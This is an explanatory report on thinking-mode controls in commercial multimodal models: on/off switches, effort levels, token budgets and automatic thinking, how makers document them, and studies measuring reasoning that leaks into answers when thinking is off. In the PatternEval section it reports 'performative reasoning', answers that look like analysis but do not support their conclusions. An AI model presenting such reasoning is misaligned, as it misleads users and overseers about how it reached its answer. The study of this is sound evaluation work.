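# Can the thinking controls of commercial multimodal models be trusted?

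## What is a thinking mode, and what would it mean to trust the switch?

A thinking mode is a setting in which an AI language model writes out intermediate reasoning before giving a final answer. In non-thinking mode, the model is supposed to answer directly. Many commercial multimodal models (language models that accept images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text) now offer both modes and ways to adjust how much they reason.

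A language model processes text as tokens. A short, common word is usually one token, while a long or rare one may take several. Qwen3.8-27B, a multimodal model released in August 2026, has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, according to the model card from Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba. At each step, the model calculates how likely each token is to come next, adds one to the text and repeats. For images, a component called a vision encoder turns the picture into a series of numerical vectors, which go into the input alongside the question's tokens.

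Writing out reasoning can help a model because everything it has written so far feeds into the calculation of the next token. A model that must answer at once has a fixed amount of computation to get from the question to the first token of the answer. If it writes down a partial result first, later steps can build on that result. The gain can be large. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), a study of text-only models, Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the problems in AIME24, taken from a US mathematics competition for school students, with thinking on and 24% with thinking off. Its outputs averaged 11,394 tokens with thinking on and 4,062 with it off. Every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so even 4,062 tokens is far more than a direct answer needs.

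Thinking makes a response more expensive and slower. Under the pricing rules in Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, customers pay for thinking tokens as well as output tokens. They pay for the full reasoning even though the service returns at most a summary of it. In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini-2.5-Flash open-ended questions about radiology images. Answers took 1.55 seconds on average without thinking and 6.62 seconds with it.

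### One request, two modes

A hybrid model is one set of trained weights that offers both modes. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) defines the arrangement as an interface in which a single model has two response behaviours and a control token in the query selects between them. Some makers train and run two separate models instead, but they then have to maintain both.

Suppose a developer sends Qwen3.8-27B a picture of a bar chart and a question about it. The request contains the image's address, the question and, if the developer wants a direct answer, a parameter named enable_thinking set to "false". A small program called a chat template turns the request into a single text, with markers showing where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's turn begins. The model receives this text but not the parameter, which the template applies. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template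 Teaches Us* (2025) shows the few lines of code that do this in the earlier Qwen3 models. They add an empty reasoning block, which is an opening tag and a closing tag with nothing between them. The model therefore starts from a text in which the reasoning already appears to be over, and continues with the answer.

With thinking on, the prompt ends just after the opening tag, so the model's first tokens fall inside the reasoning block, according to *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, a community project that patches the official template. The model writes its reasoning, then the closing tag, then the answer. The server splits the output at the closing tag and returns the reasoning and the answer in separate fields. The Qwen3 template of April 2025 instead added no tag when thinking was on, so the model could open a reasoning block or not.

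This procedure leaves the model's ability to reason intact. The same weights run in both modes, and the empty block is text that the trained model usually follows with a direct answer. A similar trick works to some extent on reasoning models that have no off switch. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), another text-only study, fills the reasoning block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and then closes it. Makers of closed models generally do not publish their templates, so outsiders can only infer how closely those products follow the same pattern.

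In an invented example, a user has a chart of annual sales at three shops. Between 2023 and 2025, sales rose from 80 to 100 at North, from 40 to 54 at Central and from 20 to 29 at South. The user asks what Central sold in 2025. In non-thinking mode, the model replies "54". In thinking mode, it first writes that the legend shows Central in grey and that the grey bar for 2025 ends just below the line for 55, and then it replies "54". The user gets the same answer but pays for perhaps fifty extra tokens.

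Next the user asks which shop grew fastest in percentage terms. North has the tallest bars and the largest absolute increase, so a model answering directly could easily choose "North". With thinking on, the model can read off all six values, work out growth of 25%, 35% and 45%, and answer "South". The extra tokens are worthwhile here if the readings are right. If the model misreads South's last bar as 24, it will calculate South's growth as 20% and answer "Central", even though its arithmetic is correct.

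### Four kinds of control

*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison on text-only benchmarks, treats every thinking control as a parameter *m* that governs how many tokens the model may use for a chain of reasoning τ before the answer *a*. The parameter can have two values (think and no_think), a few named levels (such as low, mid and high), or any number of tokens from zero to a maximum.

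A thinking control with two values is an on/off switch. An effort level is a named setting that guides how much the model reasons without specifying a numerical amount. In Qwen3.8, the template applies the effort level by adding a written instruction to the system block, the part of the prompt that holds standing instructions. Because the setting works through a written instruction, the model may follow it more or less closely.

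A thinking budget is a number of thinking tokens, which can be either a target or a limit. When it is a target, the model tries to meet it but may miss, and Google warns that its models may use more or fewer tokens than the budget. When it is a limit, the serving software counts the tokens and ends the reasoning once they run out, even if the model hasn't reached a conclusion. A cap on the whole output differs from both because it also counts the tokens in the answer. Hong and colleagues capped all responses at 4,000 tokens and had to rerun the thinking model in a few cases where it failed under that cap.

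With automatic thinking, the system picks a value of *m* for each request. Makers call this dynamic or adaptive thinking. Ning and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing it. The model can decide in a single pass, following instructions in its prompt. A separate component, called a router, can read the request first and send it to a mode or a model. Or the model can start in non-thinking mode and switch to thinking partway through if there is a sign of uncertainty, such as the word "wait" in the output or probability spread over many possible next tokens.

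| Control | What someone sets | Who usually chooses | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off switch | One of two modes | End user or developer | How long the reasoning runs when on |
| Effort level | A named level | End user or developer | How many tokens a level amounts to |
| Thinking budget | A number of tokens | Developer | How much of the budget the model uses |
| Automatic thinking | Nothing, or permission to choose | Model or router | Whether the model thinks, and how much |

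The person who types the question often can't choose the thinking setting. A developer who builds an app on a model can fix the setting in code, and the app's users may never learn of it. If the developer sets nothing, the model maker's default applies, which is thinking on for Qwen3.8-27B and automatic thinking for most Gemini models. One parameter can also combine several kinds of control. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a thinking budget of 0 turns thinking off, −1 makes it automatic, and a positive number sets an actual budget.

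### Compliance, benefit and fit

Trusting such a control can mean expecting the setting to change what the model does (compliance), expecting thinking to improve the answer on the task in question (benefit), or expecting the model to think when that helps and not otherwise (fit).

Compliance with an off switch means that the model reliably gives a short, direct answer, and it can be partial. In the text-only tests of *Path-Lock Expert*, hybrid models responded to the control token, but their non-thinking outputs were still longer than those of a model tuned only for direct answers and still contained some of the words that mark second thoughts. For effort levels and budgets, compliance means that the model uses fewer thinking tokens when the setting is lowered and stays within any limit.

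*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the setting itself, an empty reasoning block and a short output can each mislead an observer who is checking for compliance. The paper studies language models on text questions and splits each response into the final answer *A* and the visible text *T* before it. For the sum 42 + 79, the reply "Let me think about this. The answer is 121" has some text before the answer but no reasoning in it, while "40 + 79 = 119, so 121" is shorter but contains a calculation.

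Lei and colleagues' strictest measure, the empty-thinking rate, is the share of responses that contain an answer and nothing else of substance. The explicit inference rate is the share in which a second language model judges that *T* contains a step such as a computation, a comparison or an elimination. Five human annotators agreed with these labels 98.8% of the time on average. Another score measures how closely *T* relates to the question, but a paraphrase of the question can score high, so they do not treat it as proof of reasoning.

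Reasoning leakage is deliberation that appears in the visible answer even though thinking is off. None of these measures captures the model's internal computation, so a model that answers only "121" complies, whatever it computes internally.

To measure the benefit of thinking, a tester runs the same model on the same questions in both modes and subtracts the accuracy without thinking from the accuracy with it. The result applies only to that model and task. On the text benchmarks of Ning and colleagues, keeping thinking on raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B from 53.3% to 70.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 but lowered it from 35.9% to 21.6% on a set of programming problems. Comparisons between separate thinking and non-thinking models are weaker evidence about a switch, because the models also differ in their training. In one such comparison, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports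 that thinking variants scored 77.5% and non-thinking variants 66.6% on MathVista (mathematics with pictures), but 54.1% and 58.4% on LogiQA2 (logic in text).

Poor compliance makes the benefit of thinking harder to measure. If the model reasons at length in its visible answer with thinking off, subtracting its thinking-off score from its thinking-on score compares one kind of thinking with another and may understate the gain.

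Fit is a property of many requests taken together. In the chart example, a control with good fit would skip the reasoning for Central's sales and use it for the growth rates. Google roughly sorts text examples for developers: finding where DeepMind was founded needs no thinking, comparing electric and hybrid cars benefits from some, and a competition mathematics problem calls for the maximum. Developers are responsible for fit when they set the control by hand, but with automatic thinking it depends on the product.

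To test fit, we need to know how the model would have answered in the other mode. If it gets a question right in both modes, thinking was unnecessary, and it gets some questions right only without thinking. One run in each mode may not show which case applies, because answers vary between runs. Hong and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Flash the same yes-or-no radiology questions three times in each mode. All three answers matched for 87% of the questions without thinking and 78% with it.

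A control can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 25 hybrid multimodal model configurations with thinking on and off, using 2,415 prompts with images. They picked prompts that tend to provoke faulty responses, so their rates do not describe everyday use. Thinking raised the accuracy of Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, from 66.5% to 73.2%. But with thinking off, 47.4% of its answers contained leaked reasoning, so a developer who had switched thinking off to get clean, short replies would often not have got them on these prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did well on both tests. Thinking raised its accuracy from 59.2% to 74.9%, and 0.3% of its non-thinking answers contained leaked reasoning.

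The radiology study shows the reverse of the Kimi result. It tested spring 2025 versions of Gemini-2.5-Flash and Seed1.5-VL, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Turning thinking on raised average response times from between 0.8 and 1.8 seconds to between 2.6 and 10.5 seconds, but it barely changed scores on open-ended questions. Seed1.5-VL went from 51.5% to 51.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 46.7% to 46.2%. Hong and colleagues did not check the non-thinking answers for leakage, though such quick replies leave little room for long deliberation.

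Seed1.5-VL also shows poor fit, because it thought more on a task where thinking helped less. It spent an average of 273 thinking tokens on open-ended questions, where thinking raised its score by 0.1 points, and only about 106 on describing images, where thinking raised its score by 1.3 points. These are small differences between averages. Prompting the model to think carefully and not to ignore details of the image raised its average for captions to only 142 tokens.

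## What controls do commercial multimodal models offer, and what do their makers promise?

In 2025, developers could turn thinking off in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or specify a number of thinking tokens for either one. The companies' newest top models, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, offer neither option. Developers instead choose a named level, and the model decides how much to think on each request.

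Developers make these choices in requests to an API (application programming interface), through which software sends work to a model. In Google's current models the setting is thinkingLevel, according to the guide for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. Anthropic uses two fields. The thinking field selects a mode, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, and the effort field sets one of up to five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), according to *Effort*. OpenAI has one parameter, reasoning.effort, which appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and is also used for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

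| Model | Setting | Accepted values | Default | Can a developer turn thinking off? | Token budget | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | thinkingLevel | low, medium, high | Automatic thinking | No | None documented | Google, 16 Nov 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | thinkingLevel | minimal, low, medium, high | medium | Not with certainty | Accepted for older code | Google, June 2026 |
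| Gemini 3.1 Pro | thinkingLevel | low, medium, high | high | No | Accepted for older code | Google, June 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | thinkingBudget | 0 to 24,576, or −1 | Automatic thinking | Yes, with 0 | Yes | Google, June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | thinking, effort | adaptive; five levels | Automatic thinking, high effort | No | No | Anthropic, 25 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | thinking, effort | adaptive; five levels | Automatic thinking, medium effort | No | No | Anthropic, 25 Nov 2026 |
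| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | thinking, effort | adaptive, between_tools; five levels | Automatic thinking, high effort | Only the thinking before a response | No | Anthropic, 25 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | thinking, effort | adaptive, disabled; five levels | Automatic thinking, medium effort | Yes, at high effort or below | No | Anthropic, 25 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | thinking, effort | adaptive, disabled; five levels | Off, high effort | Yes | No | Anthropic, 25 Nov 2026 |
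| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | reasoning.effort | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium (Sol) | No off value | Named levels only | OpenAI, undated |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | reasoning.effort | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, with none | Named levels only | OpenAI, undated |

OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra for visual work such as matching product photos to catalogue entries and comparing technical drawings. It advises developers to start with the thinking control at medium, but also offers an off value called "none". The name doesn't prove that the model stops reasoning, and the low rate of leaked reasoning in GPT-5.5 can't be assumed to hold for a later model.

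Several Chinese models, among them Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.6 and the older Seed1.5-VL, can also run with thinking on or off.

### Google's levels

Google introduced thinking levels with Gemini 3 in November 2025. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) presented them as a simpler control over the maximum depth of a model's thinking. Google describes the levels in words and doesn't tie them to token counts. *Thinking*, Google's guide for cloud customers, recommends the low level for simple tasks where speed matters and the high level for work such as multi-step planning.

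Google states in its June 2026 developer guide that the lowest thinking level, minimal, matches a no-thinking setting for most queries. However, the model may still think very briefly on complex coding tasks, and minimal does not guarantee that thinking is off. Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't support minimal, and developers can't turn its thinking off. In the same guide, Google recommends thinking levels for Gemini 3 and later models and reserves token budgets for the 2.5 series.

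Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the minimal thinking level, but the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and all three versions of Gemini 4 (Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon) reject it. The lowest level developers can request in those models is low. In November 2026 Google stated that developers cannot disable thinking in any Gemini 3 or later model. The image model Gemini 3 Pro Image is more restricted still and accepts only high.

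For the 2.5 series, developers can set a thinking budget of up to 24,576 tokens in Flash and Flash-Lite and up to 32,768 in Pro. The minimum for Pro is 128, so developers could not turn its thinking off even in 2025. Google warns that a budget of 0 only stops the service from returning separate thought content, and that reasoning-style text might still appear in the answer.

Google's guides for different services conflict. The June developer guide and the Firebase guide say that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite does not think by default, but the cloud guide lists its default as automatic thinking with up to 8,192 tokens. The cloud guide also contains sample code that sends a budget of 1,024 tokens to Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a comment that 0 would turn thinking off. The sample may be out of date, but a developer who copied it would expect to be able to turn thinking off, which the model doesn't allow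 under Google's general rule.

### Anthropic's move from budgets to effort levels

Anthropic withdrew token budgets in stages. Claude models of the 4.5 generation think only if the developer turns thinking on and sets a budget (`budget_tokens`) of at least 1,024 tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls this budget a target rather than a strict cap. The company advises developers to start near the minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 tokens or more for complex ones.

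Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 accept both budgets and adaptive thinking, Anthropic's name for automatic thinking. Budgets still work in these models, but Anthropic has deprecated them, which means developers should stop using them. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 reject budgets but accept the value "disabled". Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reject both budgets and "disabled".

The other recent Claude models differ in when they accept "disabled". Sonnet 5 accepts it at any effort level, Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 accept it only at high effort or below, and Opus 5.5 never accepts it. Sonnet 5.5 also rejects "disabled" but has a setting of its own, between_tools. With it, the model doesn't think before it responds, but it still writes short progress updates between its calls to outside tools such as a search engine. If the request involves no tools, the response contains only text.

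The move from budgets to adaptive thinking allowed Claude to skip thinking entirely. With a budget, it thinks on every request, but with adaptive thinking, it first judges whether thinking would improve the answer. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes thinking as optional for the model. Anthropic lists thinking as "always on" for Fable 5.2, which means that the developer can't turn it off, but the model can still answer an easy question without thinking.

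Unlike thinking budgets, effort levels guide the whole response, including the thinking, the answer and any tool calls. In its migration guide for Fable 5, Anthropic told developers that budget_tokens "has no direct replacement". According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide to its coding product, effort also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it works through a task before checking in with the user. A developer who lowers effort to save thinking tokens may therefore also get less verification.

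The effort setting's effect on the visible answer varies by model. Anthropic reports that changing the setting does not reliably shorten Opus 5's responses and barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's. It recommends asking for shorter answers in the prompt.

Changing the effort level during a conversation can also cost money. Model services often keep a prompt cache, a stored copy of their processing of earlier text, and charge less when they can reuse it. In an example from Anthropic, a script asks Opus 5.5 three questions about a passage from a novel. For the second question, the service reuses 3,546 tokens from the cache. When the script lowers effort from medium to low for the third, the service reuses none and stores the 3,546 tokens again. Some newer models let a developer change effort for a single message without losing the cache, though this feature is still in beta.

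### Which promises are firm

Makers have claimed that automatic thinking gives better results. In May 2026, *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud business and a reseller of Claude, said that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget. The guide gives no figures to support this claim, and independent comparisons are the proper test of it.

Anthropic has also weakened its description of how often Claude thinks. The AWS guide of May 2026 listed high effort as a level at which Claude always thinks, although its main text used "almost always". An earlier version of Anthropic's own guide used "almost always" for high and "always" for xhigh and max. By 31 October 2026, Anthropic promised only that Claude thinks at high effort on most requests that benefit from it, and stated that no level guarantees thinking on every request. Anthropic also said that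 thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer.

Suppose a hospital's software asks Claude to compare two scans, and the developer wants the model to think every time. Anthropic's documentation doesn't guarantee this, even at max effort. Anthropic suggests adding a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" to the prompt to make thinking more likely, but advises developers to measure the effect because it can depend on the exact wording.

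The firmest numerical limit that Anthropic and Google offer is a cap on the whole output. Anthropic promises that Claude never generates past max_tokens, whereas effort is soft guidance and guarantees no token count. In a task with several tool calls, though, each request has its own cap, so max_tokens doesn't limit the cost of the whole task. Google likewise describes max_output_tokens as a hard cutoff that its infrastructure enforces. (How closely models keep to budgets and levels in practice is a separate question, which tests have to answer.)

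A hard cap can cut off the answer, because it applies to thinking and answer tokens combined. Google warns that its cap doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking. If Gemini reaches the limit while still reasoning, it returns a truncated or empty answer, and the customer still pays for the thinking tokens. A developer who sets a 20-token cap because they expect a one-word answer about a bar chart could pay for 20 tokens of reasoning and receive no answer. Both companies recommend a lower level to save tokens without truncation.

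Like Google, Anthropic doesn't let developers read the full reasoning. Claude's API returns at most a summary written by a separate model. From Opus 4.7 onwards, it omits the summary unless the developer asks for it. The response then contains a thinking block with no text, which someone could easily mistake for proof that the model didn't think. Anthropic still charges for the hidden tokens. On several recent models, requests for Claude to write its internal reasoning in the answer may also be refused.

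A developer can instead check the number of thinking tokens, which Anthropic and Google report with each response. But that number doesn't include any reasoning that the model writes in the answer itself.

### What happens to older requests

A company may keep using the same request as it moves from one model to the next. Suppose a firm built software in late 2025 that reads photographs of receipts with Claude Opus 4.5, and its developers later change only the model name. Under Anthropic's rules of 25 November 2026, the outcome depends on what the request contains.

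| Thinking field in the request | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token budget | Thinks toward the budget | Thinks toward the budget (deprecated) | Error | Error | Error |
| "disabled" | Off | Off | Off | Off at high effort or below, otherwise error | Error |
| "adaptive" | Error | Automatic thinking | Automatic thinking | Automatic thinking | Automatic thinking |
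| No field | Off | Off | Off | Automatic thinking | Automatic thinking |

In each case marked as an error, the API rejects the request with the code 400, so the software gets no answer. This may stop the receipt system, but the firm will probably notice quickly. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists the error messages, most of which name the setting to use instead. Developers can also have their software check in advance whether a model accepts "disabled" or between_tools.

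A request with no thinking field causes no error on any of these models, so a change in its effect is easier to miss. Opus 4.8 handles such a request from the receipt software without thinking, but Opus 5 may think, which makes the answer slower and more expensive. The thinking can also use up the output cap if the developers set it for only a short answer. Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many makers' models, advises developers in *AI Gateway Anthropic Reasoning* to check the defaults when they move between models.

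Default effort levels also change between models. Opus 5 defaults to high, Opus 5.5 to medium and Fable 5.2 to high again. A firm that never sets a level would get less effort when it moved to Opus 5.5 and more when it moved to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* notes that requests that set no level still succeed, and that the change shows up only in cost, speed and results. Google announced in *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* that it had lowered the default from high to medium.

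Developers who set a level explicitly aren't affected when the default changes, but the same level can mean different amounts of work on different models. Anthropic warns that a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5, and describes Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. It therefore advises developers to test several levels on their own tasks whenever they change models.

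Written instructions can also lose their effect. Some developers discourage thinking with a line in the prompt such as "answer directly without deliberating". Fable 5.1 usually follows it, but in Anthropic's tests the line didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Software that relied on the line to stay under a small token cap can reach the cap before the model starts its answer. Anthropic advises developers to delete such lines and lower the effort level.

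Thinking can also be turned off unexpectedly. If a developer changes the thinking setting partway through a turn, for instance after Claude has asked for a web search but before the software returns the results, Anthropic's API disables thinking for that request without reporting an error. The developer can find out only by checking the response for thinking blocks.

Gemini 3 models still accept a token budget for thinking so that older software keeps running, but Google warns that using one with Gemini 3 Pro may cause unexpected performance. A request to a Gemini 3 model fails if it contains both a budget and a thinking level. A request that sets the level to "minimal" also fails on Gemini 3.7 Flash, even if it worked on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

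The result can also depend on which Google service receives the request. Google's cloud service returns an error if a developer sends a thinking level to a model older than Gemini 3, but Google's newer Interactions API lists low, medium and high as supported levels for the Gemini 2.5 models.

Software that sits between the developer and the model can change a setting before it reaches the model. Vercel's gateway offers one shared set of effort levels for models from different makers. For Gemini 3 models, it maps low to low and every other level to high, so a developer who wants medium has to use Google's own parameter. Docker, which makes developer tools, offers a similar shared setting. It warns that a value the model doesn't support causes an error with OpenAI, while for other providers its software may map the value to another one or ignore it.

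Sometimes the documentation and the service don't match. *reasoning_effort*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that the service rejected the value "minimal" for Gemini 3 Flash, although Google's documentation listed it as valid. The user had sent the request through an interface that accepts OpenAI's format. The error message listed "high", "low", "medium" and "none" as the valid values, although Google's developer guide states that Gemini 3 Flash has no setting that turns thinking off completely. This is one user's report about a preview model, and Google may have fixed the problem since.

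### Menus in consumer apps

People who use a chatbot app have fewer choices than developers. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a menu next to the send button in the Claude app lets users choose a model, an effort level and, for some models, whether thinking is on. The menu marks each model's default effort level. On business plans, an administrator can remove models or effort levels from the menu and choose the starting settings for new chats.

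Developers using the API can disable thinking in Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, and can stop Sonnet 5.5 from thinking before it responds. App users can't do any of this. The menu has no thinking switch for models whose thinking the app keeps on, and Anthropic tells users who want less thinking to choose a lower effort level.

Developers pay for each token, while app subscribers who choose a higher level wait longer and reach their plan's usage limit sooner. The app shows a timer while Claude thinks and lets users open a summary of the reasoning, but Anthropic's instructions don't describe a way to set the number of tokens. A researcher who tests Haiku 5.5 through the API with thinking disabled is using a setting that people can't select for the same model in the app.

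## When thinking is switched off, does the model stop reasoning?

Turning thinking off usually removes the separate reasoning block from a response, but many multimodal models then reason in the answer itself. Whether such a model has stopped reasoning depends on whether "off" means no reasoning block, no reasoning in the visible answer, or no internal computation on the question.

With thinking off, a model asked about the earlier chart of three shops might return no reasoning block but begin its answer with "Let me compare the bars. North looks highest, but wait". It is still deliberating, in the answer itself. Another model might reply only "South", but it still had to work out the right shop from the picture, and no setting removes that computation.

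The question arises only for models that still have an off setting, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra.

### The reasoning block

Waiting times suggest that turning thinking off removes most or all of the hidden reasoning. Artificial Analysis' benchmark page *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the first token of the model's answer arrived after 12.84 seconds with reasoning on and 1.35 seconds with it off. A model that was still reasoning at length could hardly start its answer so quickly.

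Token counts support the same conclusion. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave models a string of identical items and asked how many there were, a text-only task for which the right reply is a single number. Across the 77 hybrid models for which they could verify that disabling thinking had worked, the median model used 224 times as many tokens with thinking on as with it off. Because the comparison included only these models, it doesn't measure how often disabling thinking works.

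Switching thinking off has not always worked. A developer set a thinking budget of 0 in the April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to translate a Japanese sentence. The service reported 107 thinking tokens, according to the forum thread *Gemini-2.5-flash-preview-04-17 not honoring thinking_budget=0*. The reported total of 193 tokens included only the prompt and the answer, so a developer who checked only the total would have missed the thinking. A reply from Google's side acknowledged that the model still thought a little in rare cases and promised that customers wouldn't pay for it. The developer later confirmed that the problem was gone.

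The reported counts can also be missing or hard to interpret. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tests how readily models give in when a user disputes their answers, ran nine models without thinking or with minimal reasoning. Some models return no count of thinking tokens even with thinking disabled. In these tests, 892 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's replies to arithmetic questions stopped at the length limit, although some reported as few as three output tokens. Something other than the visible reply may have used up the limit, and the paper does not rule out hidden computation. Hidden computation would fit Google's caveat that its lowest thinking level doesn't guarantee that thinking is off.

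A count of zero reasoning tokens doesn't prove that the model answered directly, either, so someone has to read the answers to check. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, notes that a model can write out its steps in its visible answer and still return no hidden reasoning tokens.

### Deliberation in the visible answer

The fullest evidence on visible answers comes from Wang and colleagues, at Tencent and several Chinese research institutions. They ran each of 25 model configurations twice on a benchmark called PatternEval, changing only the thinking control between runs. Of the benchmark's 2,415 image prompts, 1,181 test visual perception (such as recognising or locating objects), 579 involve reading text or charts, and 655 call for knowledge or reasoning about science and other subjects.

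A judge model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, then looked at the image and the visible answer and checked for four failures:

- Chain-of-thought leakage is deliberation in the final answer that belongs in the reasoning block. Examples are "let me look first", a correction halfway through, or a leftover thinking tag.
- Response repetition means restating the same content or conclusion so often that the answer becomes harder to use.
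- Logical contradiction means that the answer retains two claims that can't both be true, such as two different counts of the same objects.
- Performative reasoning looks like analysis but doesn't support the conclusion. An answer might identify a plant from its "overall visual characteristics" without naming any of them.

An answer can have several failures at once. If a contradiction occurs inside leaked deliberation, however, the judge counts it only as leakage. The Trigger rate is the percentage of answers with at least one failure, and the gap is the difference between the two modes:

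Trigger rate = 100% × (answers with at least one failure) ÷ (all answers)

Gap = Trigger rate without thinking − Trigger rate with thinking

All 25 configurations had a higher Trigger rate in non-thinking mode. The gap exceeded 20 percentage points for 17 of them and ranged from 2.86 points for GPT-5.4 to 48.64 for Kimi-K2.6. The table lists nine of the configurations. Its last column shows how many percentage points thinking added to accuracy, as judged by a second model, Qwen3-Max.

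| Model | Any failure, thinking off | Any failure, thinking on | Leakage, thinking off | Leakage, thinking on | Accuracy gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 75.94% | 68.99% | 32.22% | 13.50% | −2.09 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 49.63% | 0.99% | 47.39% | 0.13% | +6.72 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.67% | 12.53% | 2.12% | 0.17% | +13.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.18% | 3.59% | 30.35% | 1.45% | +8.18 |
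| Qwen3.7-Max | 26.77% | 5.56% | 22.28% | 3.98% | +5.23 |
| Mimo-v2.5 | 24.92% | 11.04% | 16.47% | 3.41% | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.06% | 3.55% | 18.93% | 1.93% | +6.58 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 6.94% | 3.13% | 4.51% | 2.09% | +6.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.04% | 0.78% | 0.29% | 0.00% | +15.70 |

The leakage columns are the most direct evidence of whether the model stops reasoning. GPT-5 Nano failed in more than a third of its non-thinking answers, but most of these failures were performative reasoning, and it rarely leaked deliberation. Across all 25 configurations, leakage averaged about 22% with thinking off and 3% with it on. Only three OpenAI models and two of ByteDance's Seed models leaked in fewer than 10% of their non-thinking answers. The other 20 configurations leaked in at least 16%.

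Newer and larger models don't reliably leak less. Anthropic's rate fell from 30% in Opus 4.6 to 19% in Opus 4.8, but Kimi's rose from 42% in K2.5 to 47% in K2.6. In the Qwen3.5 series, the thinking-mode Trigger rate fell from 22% in the 4-billion-parameter model to 4% in the 397-billion-parameter model. The non-thinking rate fell from 46% to 29% as models grew to 27 billion parameters, then stayed between 28% and 33% in larger ones.

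With thinking off, the failure rate depends heavily on the kind of image question. Kimi-K2.6 had at least one failure in 88% of its answers to general reasoning questions and 83% of those about images that break familiar patterns, but only 3% of those on simple content recognition. Opus 4.8 had at least one failure in 58% of its answers about pattern-breaking images but only 1.8% of those about charts, slightly lower than its 2.5% on charts with thinking on.

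Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes a related fault in Claude Opus 5, which PatternEval doesn't cover. When thinking is off, the model can write thinking tags into its visible answer. A standing instruction not to think or reason makes this more common. The model may also write a tool call, such as a request for a web search, as ordinary text. The call then never runs, and the text stays in the conversation and affects later turns. Anthropic advises developers to keep thinking on at low effort instead, which it says gives better results on most tasks at a similar cost.

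### What the accuracy gaps add

Thinking raised accuracy in 24 of the 25 configurations. The exception was Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest Qwen model in the comparison. The switch therefore usually has an effect, even in models that leak reasoning into their visible answers. Kimi-K2.6, for example, gained 6.7 points with thinking on. If it reasoned as well in its visible answers as in its reasoning block, its accuracy should have been about the same in both modes.

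GPT-5.5 had the largest accuracy gain and the lowest leakage, as expected if its off setting removes most of the reasoning. But a large gain could also mean that the model makes especially good use of thinking. Mimo-v2.5, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gained only 0.4 points, and small gains like this are harder to interpret. Thinking may do little for the model on these prompts, or its non-thinking answers may already contain much of the useful reasoning.

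### How far the PatternEval rates can be trusted

Wang and colleagues chose their prompts to expose failures. They collected model responses and looked for recurring faults, paying particular attention to difficult cases in non-thinking mode. They then added related tasks and kept more prompts from categories where the responses varied. This selection makes the failure rates higher than in ordinary use. It probably also widens the gap between the modes, because the researchers looked hardest for faults in non-thinking mode.

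Seed-2.0-Pro, the judge, was also one of the models tested. It had the third-lowest non-thinking Trigger rate, behind GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and language models that act as judges sometimes favour their own writing. To test the candidate judges, Wang and colleagues had people label 2,500 other responses. The judges agreed well with these labels on leakage, with F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, of 90% to 95%. They did much worse on contradiction (56% to 63%) and performative reasoning (42% to 65%), so GPT-5 Nano's high failure rate is less certain than Kimi's.

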